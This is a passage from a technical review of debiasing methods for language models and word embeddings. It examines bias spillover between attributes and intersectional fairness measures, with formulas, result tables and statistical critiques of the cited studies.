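Researchers usually test a debiasing method only on the attribute it targets, so a method that reduces racial bias could increase religious bias without anyone noticing. Spillover is an increase or decrease in bias on one attribute caused by debiasing another. Cheng and colleagues found it in static embeddings, where debiasing for religion, race and gender in turn left the score for race slightly worse than before. Since 2025, three studies have measured spillover in language models, with mixed results.

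### 640 evaluations on StereoSet

Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion weights:

- Logit steering subtracts the part of each activation that lies along a bias direction, in the next-to-last layer.
- Activation patching, as they use the term, does the same in the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes the weights of the next-to-last layer.
- Prompt debiasing puts an instruction before the text, such as to treat all genders equally, with examples of unbiased statements.

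Chand and colleagues used each method to target race, religion, gender and profession in turn, for 160 interventions. They tested every altered model on all four attributes, for 640 evaluations. They scored the models with ICAT, which combines StereoSet's language modelling score (LMS) and stereotype score (SS) and is 100 for an ideal model.

ICAT improved significantly on the targeted attribute in 20.6% of 160 cases and worsened significantly on the other attributes in 31.5% of 480 cases. Chand and colleagues do not report how often targeted attributes worsened or untargeted ones improved, so these figures do not show whether harm was more common on untargeted attributes than on targeted ones. The researchers also do not name the test they used for individual runs. Still, a standard test would label only about 2.5% of cases as worse if the interventions had no effect, so chance is unlikely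 to explain most of the harm.

Averaged over all methods and models, debiasing for race lowered ICAT by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 points on profession. Chand and colleagues report a significance test only for the drop on profession (t = −2.28, p < 0.05). With 40 runs, this t value implies a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true average drop could plausibly be between 0.4 and 6.0 points. Individual runs typically differed from the average by about 9 points.

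The evidence for a specific link between race and profession is weaker than the p-value suggests. About one of the 16 combinations of target and tested attribute would pass a 5% test by chance. The 40 runs also aren't fully independent, because they reuse the same ten models and two of the four methods perform the same calculation on different numbers of layers. Targeting profession lowered ICAT on profession by 3.16 points, almost exactly as much as targeting race did. This looks more like general damage to the models than an effect of removing race in particular.

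### Lost coherence or added bias

ICAT cannot distinguish these explanations, because it falls both when a model becomes more stereotyped and when it becomes less coherent. For example, a model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If its LMS drops to 86, its ICAT falls by 3.2 points although its bias has not changed. Its ICAT would fall by about the same amount if its LMS stayed at 90 and its SS rose to about 61.8.

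Part of the harm was certainly lost coherence. The average LMS fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. Coherence also fell in some cases where debiasing one attribute appeared to reduce bias in another. The three largest reductions in stereotyping on an untargeted attribute all came from BiasEdit, and in one of them the LMS fell by more than 20%.

Another comparison of debiasing methods confirms that BiasEdit can damage a model's general abilities. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested debiased models on ordinary reasoning questions. Using BiasEdit to reduce racial bias in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on easy science questions from 76.1% to 60.4%.

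Many of the interventions also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit reduced the stereotype score on the targeted attribute in 72.5% of runs, helped by training on StereoSet sentences about that attribute. The other three methods did so in less than half of runs, with 45.0% for prompts, 42.5% for activation patching and 35.0% for logit steering. Chand and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias worsens others, but if an intervention did not reduce the targeted bias, the harm it did elsewhere is not a trade-off. They could have checked for general damage by removing random directions, as Nguyen and Tan did in their hiring experiments.

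### Small test sets and paired comparisons

Religion had both the most helpful and the most harmful spillovers, and gender came close behind. Chand and colleagues suggest that models may not separate religion clearly from other attributes, but they also point out that StereoSet has few items on religion and gender. A stereotype score near 50 on $n$ items has a standard error of about

$$\mathrm{SE}=100\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}}$$

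The standard error of a score near 50% is 5.7 points for the 78 religion items, 3.2 for the 242 gender items, 1.7 for the 827 profession items and 1.6 for the 976 race items. A single item changes the religion score by 1.3 points but the race score by only 0.1. Religion and gender, the two smallest sets, would therefore probably show the most extreme results even if every attribute were equally prone to change when another is debiased.

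These errors apply to one score taken alone. A change in the score of the same model on the same items can be much more precise, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a set happens to contain many items on which the model prefers the stereotype, this raises the score both before and after debiasing, so it largely cancels out of the difference. With a correlation $r$ between the two sets of answers, the standard error of the change is

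$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{change}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{before}}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{after}}^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{before}}\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{after}}}$$

For religion, this gives 8.0 points if the answers are unrelated ($r=0$) and 2.5 points if they are closely related ($r=0.9$).

A paired comparison can also count only the items on which the model changes its preference. Suppose debiasing changes six of the 78 religion preferences, five towards the stereotype and one away from it. The score rises by 5.1 points, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time. Six changes in the same direction would be significant (p = 0.03) and would move the score by 7.7 points. On race, six changes in the same direction would move the score by only 0.6 points.

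Pairing does not account for similarities between items. StereoSet's religion items cover only 12 terms, so a change in a model's associations with one term may affect its answers to several items at once. Miller shows that accounting for such groups of items can more than triple a standard error.

### Training on gender questions

Paraschou and colleagues looked for spillover in the models' answers. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on BBQ's gender questions and then tested them on all of BBQ's attributes. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. For a question $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the loss is

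$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Paraschou and colleagues set β, which scales the comparison, to 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one.

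The training set had 3,847 gender questions. Each question gave two pairs, each with the correct answer and one of the two wrong answers. About half of the questions were ambiguous, so their correct answer was "unknown".

Overall accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models. On race, it rose by 16.1 percentage points in Mistral, 7.5 in Llama and 1.4 in Qwen, and on nationality by 12.2, 3.8 and 2.8. The results differ between ambiguous questions and those whose story contains the answer. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

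| Attribute | Mistral, ambiguous | Mistral, answer given | Llama, ambiguous | Llama, answer given | Qwen, ambiguous | Qwen, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +6.55 | +25.48 | +11.55 | +3.49 | +1.48 | +1.31 |
| Nationality | +4.19 | +20.01 | +3.25 | +4.36 | +3.12 | +2.39 |
| Religion | +0.93 | +23.46 | +2.42 | +17.16 | +2.83 | +7.34 |
| Physical appearance | −11.02 | +25.13 | −14.34 | +20.25 | −2.41 | +8.75 |

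Every model became less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Llama's accuracy on these fell from 57.60% to 43.26%, but its accuracy on physical appearance questions with the answer in the story rose from 67.95% to 88.20%. BBQ has equal numbers of both kinds, so Llama's overall accuracy on physical appearance rose by about 3 points. Llama also lost 5.63 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 3.98 on those about disability.

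Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Here, however, the two subgroups moved in opposite directions, so the loss in one did not show in the average.

Lower accuracy on ambiguous questions means that the models named a person when they should have answered "unknown". Paraschou and colleagues did not report BBQ's bias score, so this does not show that the models followed stereotypes more often. They may have become more likely to name someone, whether or not the answer fit a stereotype. Before training, when the story contained the answer, all three models were least accurate on physical appearance, possibly because they were overusing "unknown" there. Training that made them less likely to answer "unknown" would then produce this mixture of gains and losses.

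The improvements on race and nationality are also uncertain evidence of fairer behaviour, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. They share a format and the rule that "unknown" is correct when information is missing. A model could learn that rule from gender questions and apply it to nationality without changing what it associates with Nigerians. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate learning the content from learning the format. Training a model on similar questions unrelated to social groups would show how much the format contributes.

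Answer format certainly affected Mistral's results. Before training, Mistral often failed to answer with a single letter, and the published accuracies leave out those failures. Counting them as wrong shrinks Mistral's drop in accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance from 11.0 points to about 7.6. The significance tests also overstate the significance of the results because they treat questions made from the same template as independent.

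### Nine attributes in English and French

In August 2026, Lan, Wang and colleagues reported more encouraging spillover in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. They debiased five small models for gender and race only, then measured all nine attributes in CrowS-Pairs. Three of the models were English (BERT, ALBERT and TinyBERT) and two were French (CamemBERT and FrALBERT). Their method, HEIMAT, has three steps:

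1. Ask the model to fill in a group word, for example in a sentence about the head of a technology company whose race people describe as "[blank]". Keep the five most probable words.
2. Have the model suggest related and opposite words, and use them to write sentences that differ only in the group they mention.
3. Train the model to make the same predictions for every version of a sentence.

The training loss in the third step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predictions $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for the $n$ versions are from their average $\bar p$:

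$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

Suppose a model predicts "doctor" with a probability of 0.8 and "nurse" with 0.2 for one group, and the reverse for another. The average probability of each word is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.19. The loss would be zero if the predictions were the same for both groups.

The table gives stereotype scores before and after debiasing. The ideal is 50.

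| Model | Race | Gender | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.12 → 47.48 | 58.01 → 50.00 | 62.94 → 64.15 | 71.39 → 43.81 |
| ALBERT | 51.36 → 53.49 | 57.25 → 54.25 | 51.57 → 47.17 | 59.05 → 50.48 |
| TinyBERT | 68.22 → 45.74 | 50.76 → 48.09 | 54.72 → 46.54 | 31.43 → 33.33 |
| CamemBERT | 53.04 → 41.74 | 57.01 → 52.34 | 62.45 → 37.94 | 65.22 → 62.61 |
| FrALBERT | 56.74 → 50.65 | 47.66 → 47.98 | 60.47 → 60.87 | 72.17 → 65.21 |

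Religion scores moved closer to 50 in all five models, although none had been debiased for religion. Nationality scores did not improve overall: their distance from 50 grew in three models and shrank in two, never by more than 1.3 points. CamemBERT's nationality score changed by 24.5 points, but it went from a preference for stereotypes to an almost equally strong preference against them.

Across the seven untargeted attributes and five models, 26 of 35 scores moved closer to 50. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that different biases are related inside a model. But only 7 of the 10 scores for the targeted attributes, race and gender, moved closer to 50, so the method helped them no more often than the others.

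Randomly changing a model's preferences could have a similar effect. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 70 of 100 pairs and training reverses a random fifth of its preferences, it loses 14 stereotyped choices and gains 6, so its score falls to 62. CrowS-Pairs has no meaningless option that would reveal such damage. The debiased models kept almost the same average scores on general language tasks, which suggests that any damage wasn't severe, but most of them were trained further on those tasks before being tested.

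The BERT figures warrant extra caution because they may mix two scoring methods. BERT's starting scores match those published with CrowS-Pairs, but the scores Lan and colleagues list for older debiasing methods match those of Meade and colleagues, who scored the test differently. If the debiased BERT was also scored with Meade and colleagues' newer method, part of the change in the table is due to the scoring.

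### Do attributes share the same representations?

Chand and colleagues attribute spillover to entangled representations. A model learns about religion from text that also discusses ethnicity, gender roles and jobs, so changing how it represents one of these could disturb the others. Overlapping directions can have this effect, as in static embeddings. But Chand and colleagues did not measure the angles between their four directions or check whether attributes with more overlap had more spillover. The explanation fits prompt debiasing poorly, because a prompt does not delete any direction.

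Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) later measured overlap directly in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They looked for the neurons (individual units) that contribute most to stereotyped answers. They raised each neuron's activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up how much this increased the model's preference for the stereotyped answer. For each of seven attributes, including nationality and religion but not race, they kept the top 500 neurons.

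Any two attributes shared from 11.4% to 80.8% of these neurons, depending on the model. On average, nationality shared 38% of its neurons with each of the other attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, 40% in Olmo 3 7B and 60% in Gemma 3 4B. For religion, the averages were 22%, 49% and 51%, in the same order.

This overlap is much larger than chance would produce, but the shared neurons may do more than encode bias. All the prompts were fill-in-the-blank tasks, and in Llama most of the neurons were in the last two layers, where the model is close to producing its next word. Switching off the bias neurons cut Llama's bias score by 85%, but also lowered its accuracy on general knowledge tests from 53.5% to 43.2%. Gamboa and colleagues did not test whether switching off one attribute's neurons changes bias on another.

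Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN Debias*, identified neurons that help a model avoid biased answers in one BBQ category, such as nationality, and switched them off. This also made the model worse in every other category they tested, sometimes by more than in the original one. Switching off random neurons did much less harm.

Answering questions in the different categories may depend on the same general skill rather than on knowledge about groups. In Mistral, average accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 70.9% to 4.7%, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The model had almost stopped choosing "can't answer", which is the correct option for every ambiguous question, whatever the attribute.

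Shared neurons can also make spillover helpful. Pan and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B simple questions about bias, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. They then strengthened the neurons that contributed most to the right answers. When the questions were about race, this raised the model's ICAT from 74.9 to 82.3 on race, from 70.0 to 85.5 on gender and from 62.0 to 67.8 on religion.

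Other evidence suggests that some of these mechanisms can be separated. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) broke down the activations of Gemma 2 9B into simpler components, called features, and switched off selected ones. This reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions without making the model worse at recognising which group a name suggested. But the best way to choose features differed between biases, and a choice that worked for race and gender made education bias worse.

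None of these studies tested whether overlap predicts spillover. Researchers could test this by measuring the overlap between each pair of attributes in a model, debiasing one attribute at a time, and checking whether pairs with more overlap affect each other more. They would also need to compare the results with those of random changes of the same size, to separate spillover from general damage to the model.

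## Groups defined by several attributes at once

A model can treat every race equally and every nationality equally and still treat some people far worse than others. Suppose a model screens equal numbers of Black citizens, Black foreigners, White citizens and White foreigners, and accepts them at these rates:

| | Citizens | Foreigners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| White | 20% | 80% | 50% |
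| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model could accept Black citizens four times as often as Black foreigners even if separate audits by race and by nationality found no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women.

The idea of intersectionality comes from Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term in the 1980s. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that the effects of racism and sexism are intertwined, so their combined harm to Black women is greater than the sum of their separate harms.

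### Four definitions and how they are related

Let $D=1$ mean that the model accepts a person, and let $S_1,\dots,S_d$ be the person's attributes. Parity for each attribute alone requires the same acceptance rate for every value $s$ of every attribute $S_j$:

$$P(D=1\mid S_j=s)=P(D=1)$$

Intersectional parity requires the same rate for every combination of values:

$$P(D=1\mid S_1=s_1,\dots,S_d=s_d)=P(D=1)$$

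Intersectional parity guarantees parity for each attribute, as Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*. The rate for Black applicants is a weighted average of the rates for Black citizens and Black foreigners, so if all the small groups have the same rate, the large ones do too. The opening example shows that parity for each attribute does not guarantee intersectional parity.

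Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so researchers also need a way to measure how far a model falls short. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's deviation from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the result to stay below a limit $\gamma$:

$$P(g)\times\big|P(D=1)-P(D=1\mid g)\big|\le\gamma$$

In the opening example, each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the applicants and deviates by 0.3, which gives 0.075.

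Foulds and colleagues object that this weighting protects minorities least. They give the example of a model that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the two groups are the same size, the measure is 0.175. If the minority makes up 1% of the population, it falls to about 0.007, although the model treats the minority just as badly. They propose differential fairness, which compares groups directly and ignores their size. For any two combinations of attributes $s$ and $s'$, and for every outcome $y$, it requires

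$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(D=y\mid s)}{P(D=y\mid s')}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies this is the model's score, and a score of 0 means that all groups have the same rates. In the opening example the largest ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so $\varepsilon=\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A US hiring guideline treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign, a threshold that corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.22.

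Unlike that guideline, differential fairness also compares rejection rates. If a model accepts 99% of one group and 98% of another, the acceptance rates are almost the same, but the second group is rejected twice as often, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

A limit on $\varepsilon$ for the full combinations also applies to every larger group, because a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the rates it combines. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions data, where $\varepsilon$ is 1.51 for race and gender together, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. The size-weighted measure has no such guarantee. If two small groups both score 0.01 and deviate in the same direction, the combined group scores 0.02, so an auditor has to check the larger groups separately.

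A low $\varepsilon$ also keeps the size-weighted measure, $\gamma$, low. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.22, every group's rate lies between about 80% and 125% of the overall rate. But a low $\gamma$ doesn't limit $\varepsilon$, because a very small group can have any rate without raising $\gamma$ much.

### Why deleting each attribute can leave the combination

Fairness gerrymandering is a particular problem for methods that delete directions from a model's vectors. Suppose that one coordinate of an applicant's vector is +1 for Black citizens and White foreigners, and −1 for Black foreigners and White citizens. If the four groups are the same size, this coordinate averages 0 for each race and each nationality status. LEACE, which equalises group averages in one step, would therefore leave the coordinate unchanged whether it erased race, nationality or one after the other. A linear classifier could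 still use the coordinate to favour Black citizens and White foreigners over the other two groups.

This is also a counterexample to the hypothesis of Cheng and colleagues that the subspace of intersectional bias lies where the subspaces of the single attributes meet. Their joint method for static embeddings removes the direction closest to all of the attributes' subspaces. The hypothesis may be roughly true of word vectors, but the coordinate in this example is at right angles to both the race and the nationality direction.

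To erase the coordinate, LEACE would have to treat the four combinations as one attribute with four values, which removes at most three directions. With 1,800 groups, it could have to remove up to 1,799 directions, but the vectors of base BERT have only 768 dimensions.

Real data may be less difficult than this example. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) reports that removing several attributes together also made intersectional groups harder to recover from the vectors.

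### A test on hate speech and occupations

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) is the main comparison for language processing. It examines whether debiasing for single attributes is enough or whether a method needs information about their combinations.

Their first task was to detect hate speech in English tweets, with 23,000 tweets for training and 5,000 for testing. The data give each author's gender, age (above or below the median), location (in the United States or not) and race (White or not). These labels are imperfect because a program estimated the authors' age, race and gender from their profile pictures, as Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *HateDebias*, which uses the same collection.

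Four attributes with two values each give 8 single-attribute groups, such as women, and 16 groups that specify all four attributes. Groups that specify two or three attributes, such as White women of any age and location, bring the total to 80. Subramanian and colleagues trained each method on the 8, the 16 or all 80 groups, but always measured fairness on all 80.

The second task was to distinguish nurses from surgeons using BERT's vectors for their online biographies. The attributes were gender and whether the person lived in a wealthy country, which gives eight groups. About 90% of the surgeons were men and 87% of the nurses were women.

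One of the two methods, constrained training, minimises the classifier's usual prediction error $\ell$ while limiting how far each group's true positive rate (TPR) can differ from the overall rate. For hate speech, the TPR is the share of hateful tweets that the model detects.

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_g\,\big|\mathrm{TPR}_g-\mathrm{TPR}\big|\le\nu\ \text{ for every group } g$$

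The weight $c_g$ can be set higher for groups with few positive examples, which gives them a stricter limit. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the model to reduce its errors and any penalties, and the other raises the penalty for groups that exceed their limit.

The other method extends INLP, which repeatedly trains classifiers to detect an attribute and deletes the directions they use. With several attributes, Subramanian and colleagues train a classifier $W^i$ for each group distinction and project the vectors onto the space where all of them give a score of zero:

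$$\bigcap_{i=1}^{k}N(W^i)=N\!\left(\begin{bmatrix}W^1\\ \vdots\\ W^k\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

With 80 groups, each round removed 80 dimensions, and the hate speech detector's performance collapsed after four rounds. Removing only the main direction of the combined classifiers in each round solved this problem.

The table shows the least biased version of each method that lost at most 10% of its performance on the development data. The gaps are differences from the overall TPR, in percentage points.

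| Method and groups | Hate speech, F1 | Average gap | Largest gap | Occupation, F1 | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.806 | 10.2 | 33.8 | 0.955 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| INLP, single attributes | 0.732 | 7.6 | 24.2 | 0.949 | 8.7 | 29.1 |
| INLP, full combinations | 0.736 | 6.4 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 9.0 | 31.3 |
| INLP, all groups | 0.737 | 5.4 | 19.9 | 0.904 | 8.8 | 22.4 |
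| Constraints, single attributes | 0.724 | 3.1 | 27.4 | 0.940 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Constraints, full combinations | 0.746 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 0.908 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| Constraints, all groups | 0.715 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 0.905 | 3.5 | 13.7 |

Constrained training reduced the average gap more than INLP on both tasks. On hate speech, constraints on single attributes produced the smallest average gap, but one group's rate was still 27.4 points from the overall rate. This is a milder case of fairness gerrymandering than the opening example. Constraints on all 80 groups cut the largest gap to 15.0 points but raised the average gap. Subramanian and colleagues write that constraints on all groups gave both the lowest average gap and the lowest maximum gap for hate speech, but their figures support only the claim about the maximum.

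On occupations, constraints on single attributes did at least as well as the other constraints on both measures. Giving INLP information about attribute combinations improved its results on hate speech, but on occupations it reduced the largest gap while lowering the F1 score.

The differences are uncertain because some of the groups are small. The 16 full combinations average about 310 test tweets each. If 27% of these are hateful, as in the training data, a group's TPR depends on about 84 tweets and has a standard error of about 5 points. The smallest groups have larger standard errors and are the most likely to produce the largest gap. The published table gives one result for each method, without margins of error.

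### Larger gaps with more attributes

Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested more attributes and more tasks in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*. Their ten tasks included detecting hate speech, judging the sentiment of drug reviews, and predicting from people's writing how anxious they were or how well they handled numbers. Most of the data came with up to five self-reported attributes: gender, race, age, income and education.

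They measured the largest difference between a group's TPR and the overall TPR, first for gender alone and then for combinations of gender with other attributes. The table shows some results for BERT, in percentage points. "Some" means three attributes and "all" means five, except for hate speech, where "some" means two and "all" means three.

| Task | Gender | Some attributes | All attributes | All, after debiasing |
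|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 3 | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 9 | 19 | 21 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Anxiety | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Trust in doctors | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Lalor and colleagues found that the gap often grew three- to tenfold as they added attributes. Debiasing usually preserved accuracy but did little to reduce these gaps. They conclude that current methods cannot effectively reduce bias in such tasks. For BERT, however, they used methods aimed at gender, so it is not surprising that these failed to close a gap that also involved income, race, age and education. Their results show that debiasing for one attribute is not enough, but leave open whether debiasing for all five would work.

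The growth also does not prove that the attributes interact. Some of the comparisons by Lalor and colleagues were between opposite groups, such as older women and younger men. If each of five attributes made a difference of 5 points, two groups that differed on all five could be 25 points apart just from adding the effects. Chance also contributes, because the groups are small. If the 8,395 people in the numeracy data were spread evenly over the 32 combinations of five attributes, each combination would have about 262 people, and the real groups are less even. A gap of 30 points is probably not mainly noise, but a gap of 5 or 6 points might be.

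### Removing attributes together or in turn

Whether a method debiases attributes together or one at a time affects the result, even when the goal is parity for each attribute alone. *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) compares the two approaches. Its joint method for word2vec puts the bias directions for gender, race and religion into one subspace and removes them together. The table gives scores on MAC, the average cosine distance described earlier, where 1 is ideal.

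| Attribute | Original vectors | Removed alone | Removed last of three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.794 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.880 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.930 |

Removing attributes jointly scored much better for gender and religion than removing them one at a time. For race, joint removal scored slightly worse than no debiasing, though the difference was not statistically significant. Race scored well when only two attributes were removed together, at 0.940 with religion and 0.924 with gender. MAC can hide differences between groups, so the advantage of joint removal is less certain than it appears in the table.

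Cheng, Ge and Liu also trained detectors of toxic comments while limiting how much error rates could differ between groups within each attribute. The total bias score fell from 117.5 without debiasing to 79.9 when they targeted only gender, and to 30.7 when they targeted all three attributes. The last figure uses a different formula, so the improvement from joint training may be smaller than it looks. The joint model also wrongly flagged harmless comments about Black men or White men more often than those about men, Black people or White people, so debiasing for several attributes at once does not necessarily protect their combinations.

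The order in which attributes are removed can matter a great deal. *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings* applied INLP to gender and to three racial groups. Removing the attributes one at a time tended to give extremely good or poor results, depending on which came first. Removing them together gave moderate results, whether the classifiers learned the attributes separately or in combination. The study is limited evidence for a general rule because it is a single master's thesis, from Utrecht University, and covers one type of vector.

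In a larger comparison, Lin and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech while reducing bias on age, country, ethnicity and gender one after another, in all 24 possible orders. They kept some of the old examples in the training data to stop the model from forgetting its earlier training. The average bias score, where 0 is ideal, ranged from 2.74 (age, gender, country, ethnicity) to 6.42 (country, ethnicity, gender, age).

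Lin and colleagues point out that starting with country left the most bias, an average of 5.03, compared with 4.12 to 4.18 for the other three attributes. But the six orders that started with country ranged from 2.87 to 6.42, so the choice of first attribute explains little of the variation. Orders with less bias also tended to have lower accuracy (correlation about 0.57), so some may have weakened the detector rather than debiased it more effectively. Repeating each order with different random seeds would show how much of the range comes from the order itself.

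### Too many groups and too few examples

Race, nationality and religion have many more than two values, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Five races, 30 nationalities, 6 religions and 2 genders make 5 × 30 × 6 × 2 = 1,800 groups. Including partial combinations, such as Nigerian women of any race or religion, brings the total to 3,905.

An audit of 1,800 groups with 20 examples each requires 36,000 examples. Even then, the estimate of a group's acceptance rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. Reducing that error to 2 points would take 625 examples per group, or more than 1.1 million in total.

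The acceptance rates of the most extreme groups are even less reliable than this suggests. Suppose a fair model accepts each person with a probability of 50%. Among 1,800 groups of 20 people, chance alone would probably produce at least one group with no more than 3 acceptances and another with at least 17. An auditor who compared these two groups would find that one was accepted more than five times as often as the other, a larger gap than the fourfold one in the opening example.

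Checking a model for unfair subgroups is also hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it is as hard as a learning problem thought to have no efficient solution. In practice, an auditor can train a second model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes. If the second model succeeds, it has found groups that the first model treats differently. In the opening example, race alone or nationality alone predicts only 50% of the decisions correctly, but the two together predict 80%. Kearns and colleagues used this kind of search on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

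Buyl and De Bie (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*. Smaller groups require more precise labels, but ethnicity labels are subjective, and people may report their ethnicity differently at different times and places. Dividing people into smaller groups can therefore give a false impression of precision.

### What the proposed solutions give up

Weighting each group by its size, as Kearns and colleagues do, makes the statistics manageable. A group of 20 among 36,000 people has a weight of 1/1,800, so an error of 11 points in its acceptance rate changes the weighted measure by 0.00006. But the measure would also barely change if the model rejected the whole group. Gohar and Cheng (2023) warn in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* that choosing groups because they are easy to measure can repeat the gerrymandering that these definitions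 are meant to prevent.

Smoothing keeps every group but adds imaginary examples to each. If a model accepts none of the three people in a group, the raw acceptance rate is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is infinite. Foulds and colleagues add a small number $\alpha$ to the count of each outcome. With $\alpha=1$, the group's rate becomes (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%, and its $\varepsilon$ relative to a group with a 50% rate is 0.92. With $\alpha=0.1$, the rate is about 3% and $\varepsilon$ is 2.77. For very small groups, $\varepsilon$ depends mainly on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$.

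Pooling uses information from similar groups to estimate the rate for a small one. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) recommends a hierarchical model for this and found its estimates more stable than simple counts. A simple model of this kind for race $r$ and nationality $n$ is

$$\log\frac{p_{rn}}{1-p_{rn}}=a+b_r+c_n+u_{rn}$$

Here $b_r$ is the effect of race, $c_n$ is the effect of nationality and $u_{rn}$ is the effect specific to their combination. The model keeps $u_{rn}$ close to zero unless there is strong evidence that it isn't. This makes sense if the effects of race and nationality mostly add up. In the opening example, however, $b_r$ and $c_n$ are both zero and the whole pattern is in $u_{rn}$. With only a few examples per group, the model would estimate rates near 50% for all four groups, which would hide the unfairness.

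Pooling also doesn't work for every group. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) obtained useful estimates for Black patients in a COVID-19 risk model from only 11 cases of one type of error, but its margins of error for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were too wide. Resampling the data to estimate uncertainty does not solve the problem. In a simulation in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019), one group made up 5% of the data, and resampling worked slightly worse than simple counts when the dataset was small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns against resampling for very small groups and proposes a test that adapts to the size of each group, but a valid test of a very small group will often be inconclusive.

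Regularisation adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective:

$$\min\ \{\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\psi\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $\psi$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the protected attributes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For $\psi$, Lee and colleagues use distance covariance, which detects nonlinear relationships and works for continuous attributes such as age. They calculate it for all the attributes together, so it can detect a pattern like the one in the opening example. Penalising this dependence brought average predictions closer together across combinations of gender and ethnicity in data on reoffending. When they penalised only differences between White people and everyone else, gaps remained between the other ethnic groups.

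The method reduces accuracy somewhat and requires everyone's protected attributes during training. Distance covariance also averages over pairs of people, so a tiny group has little influence on the penalty. Lee and colleagues tested the method on tabular data, not on language models.

A penalty can also reduce disparities in a model's predicted probabilities more than in its decisions. Foulds and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to meet the 80% guideline. Its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.3%, and $\varepsilon$ fell from 1.65 to 0.38 when they calculated it from the predicted probabilities. When they used the yes-or-no decisions, $\varepsilon$ fell only from 2.12 to 1.68, which still allows one group's rate to be more than five times another's.

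### Language models since 2025

Researchers who test language models can avoid part of the sample-size problem by writing as many matched prompts as they need for each group. Each comparison uses two versions of the same text, so they do not need a large sample of people from each group. *HInter* (2025) changes two attributes in a text, first separately and then together. It calls a bias hidden if neither change alone affects the model's answer but both together do. It found such cases when GPT-3.5 judged the sentiment of film reviews. But more prompts do not help if they all come from a few templates, and a single changed answer may be random.

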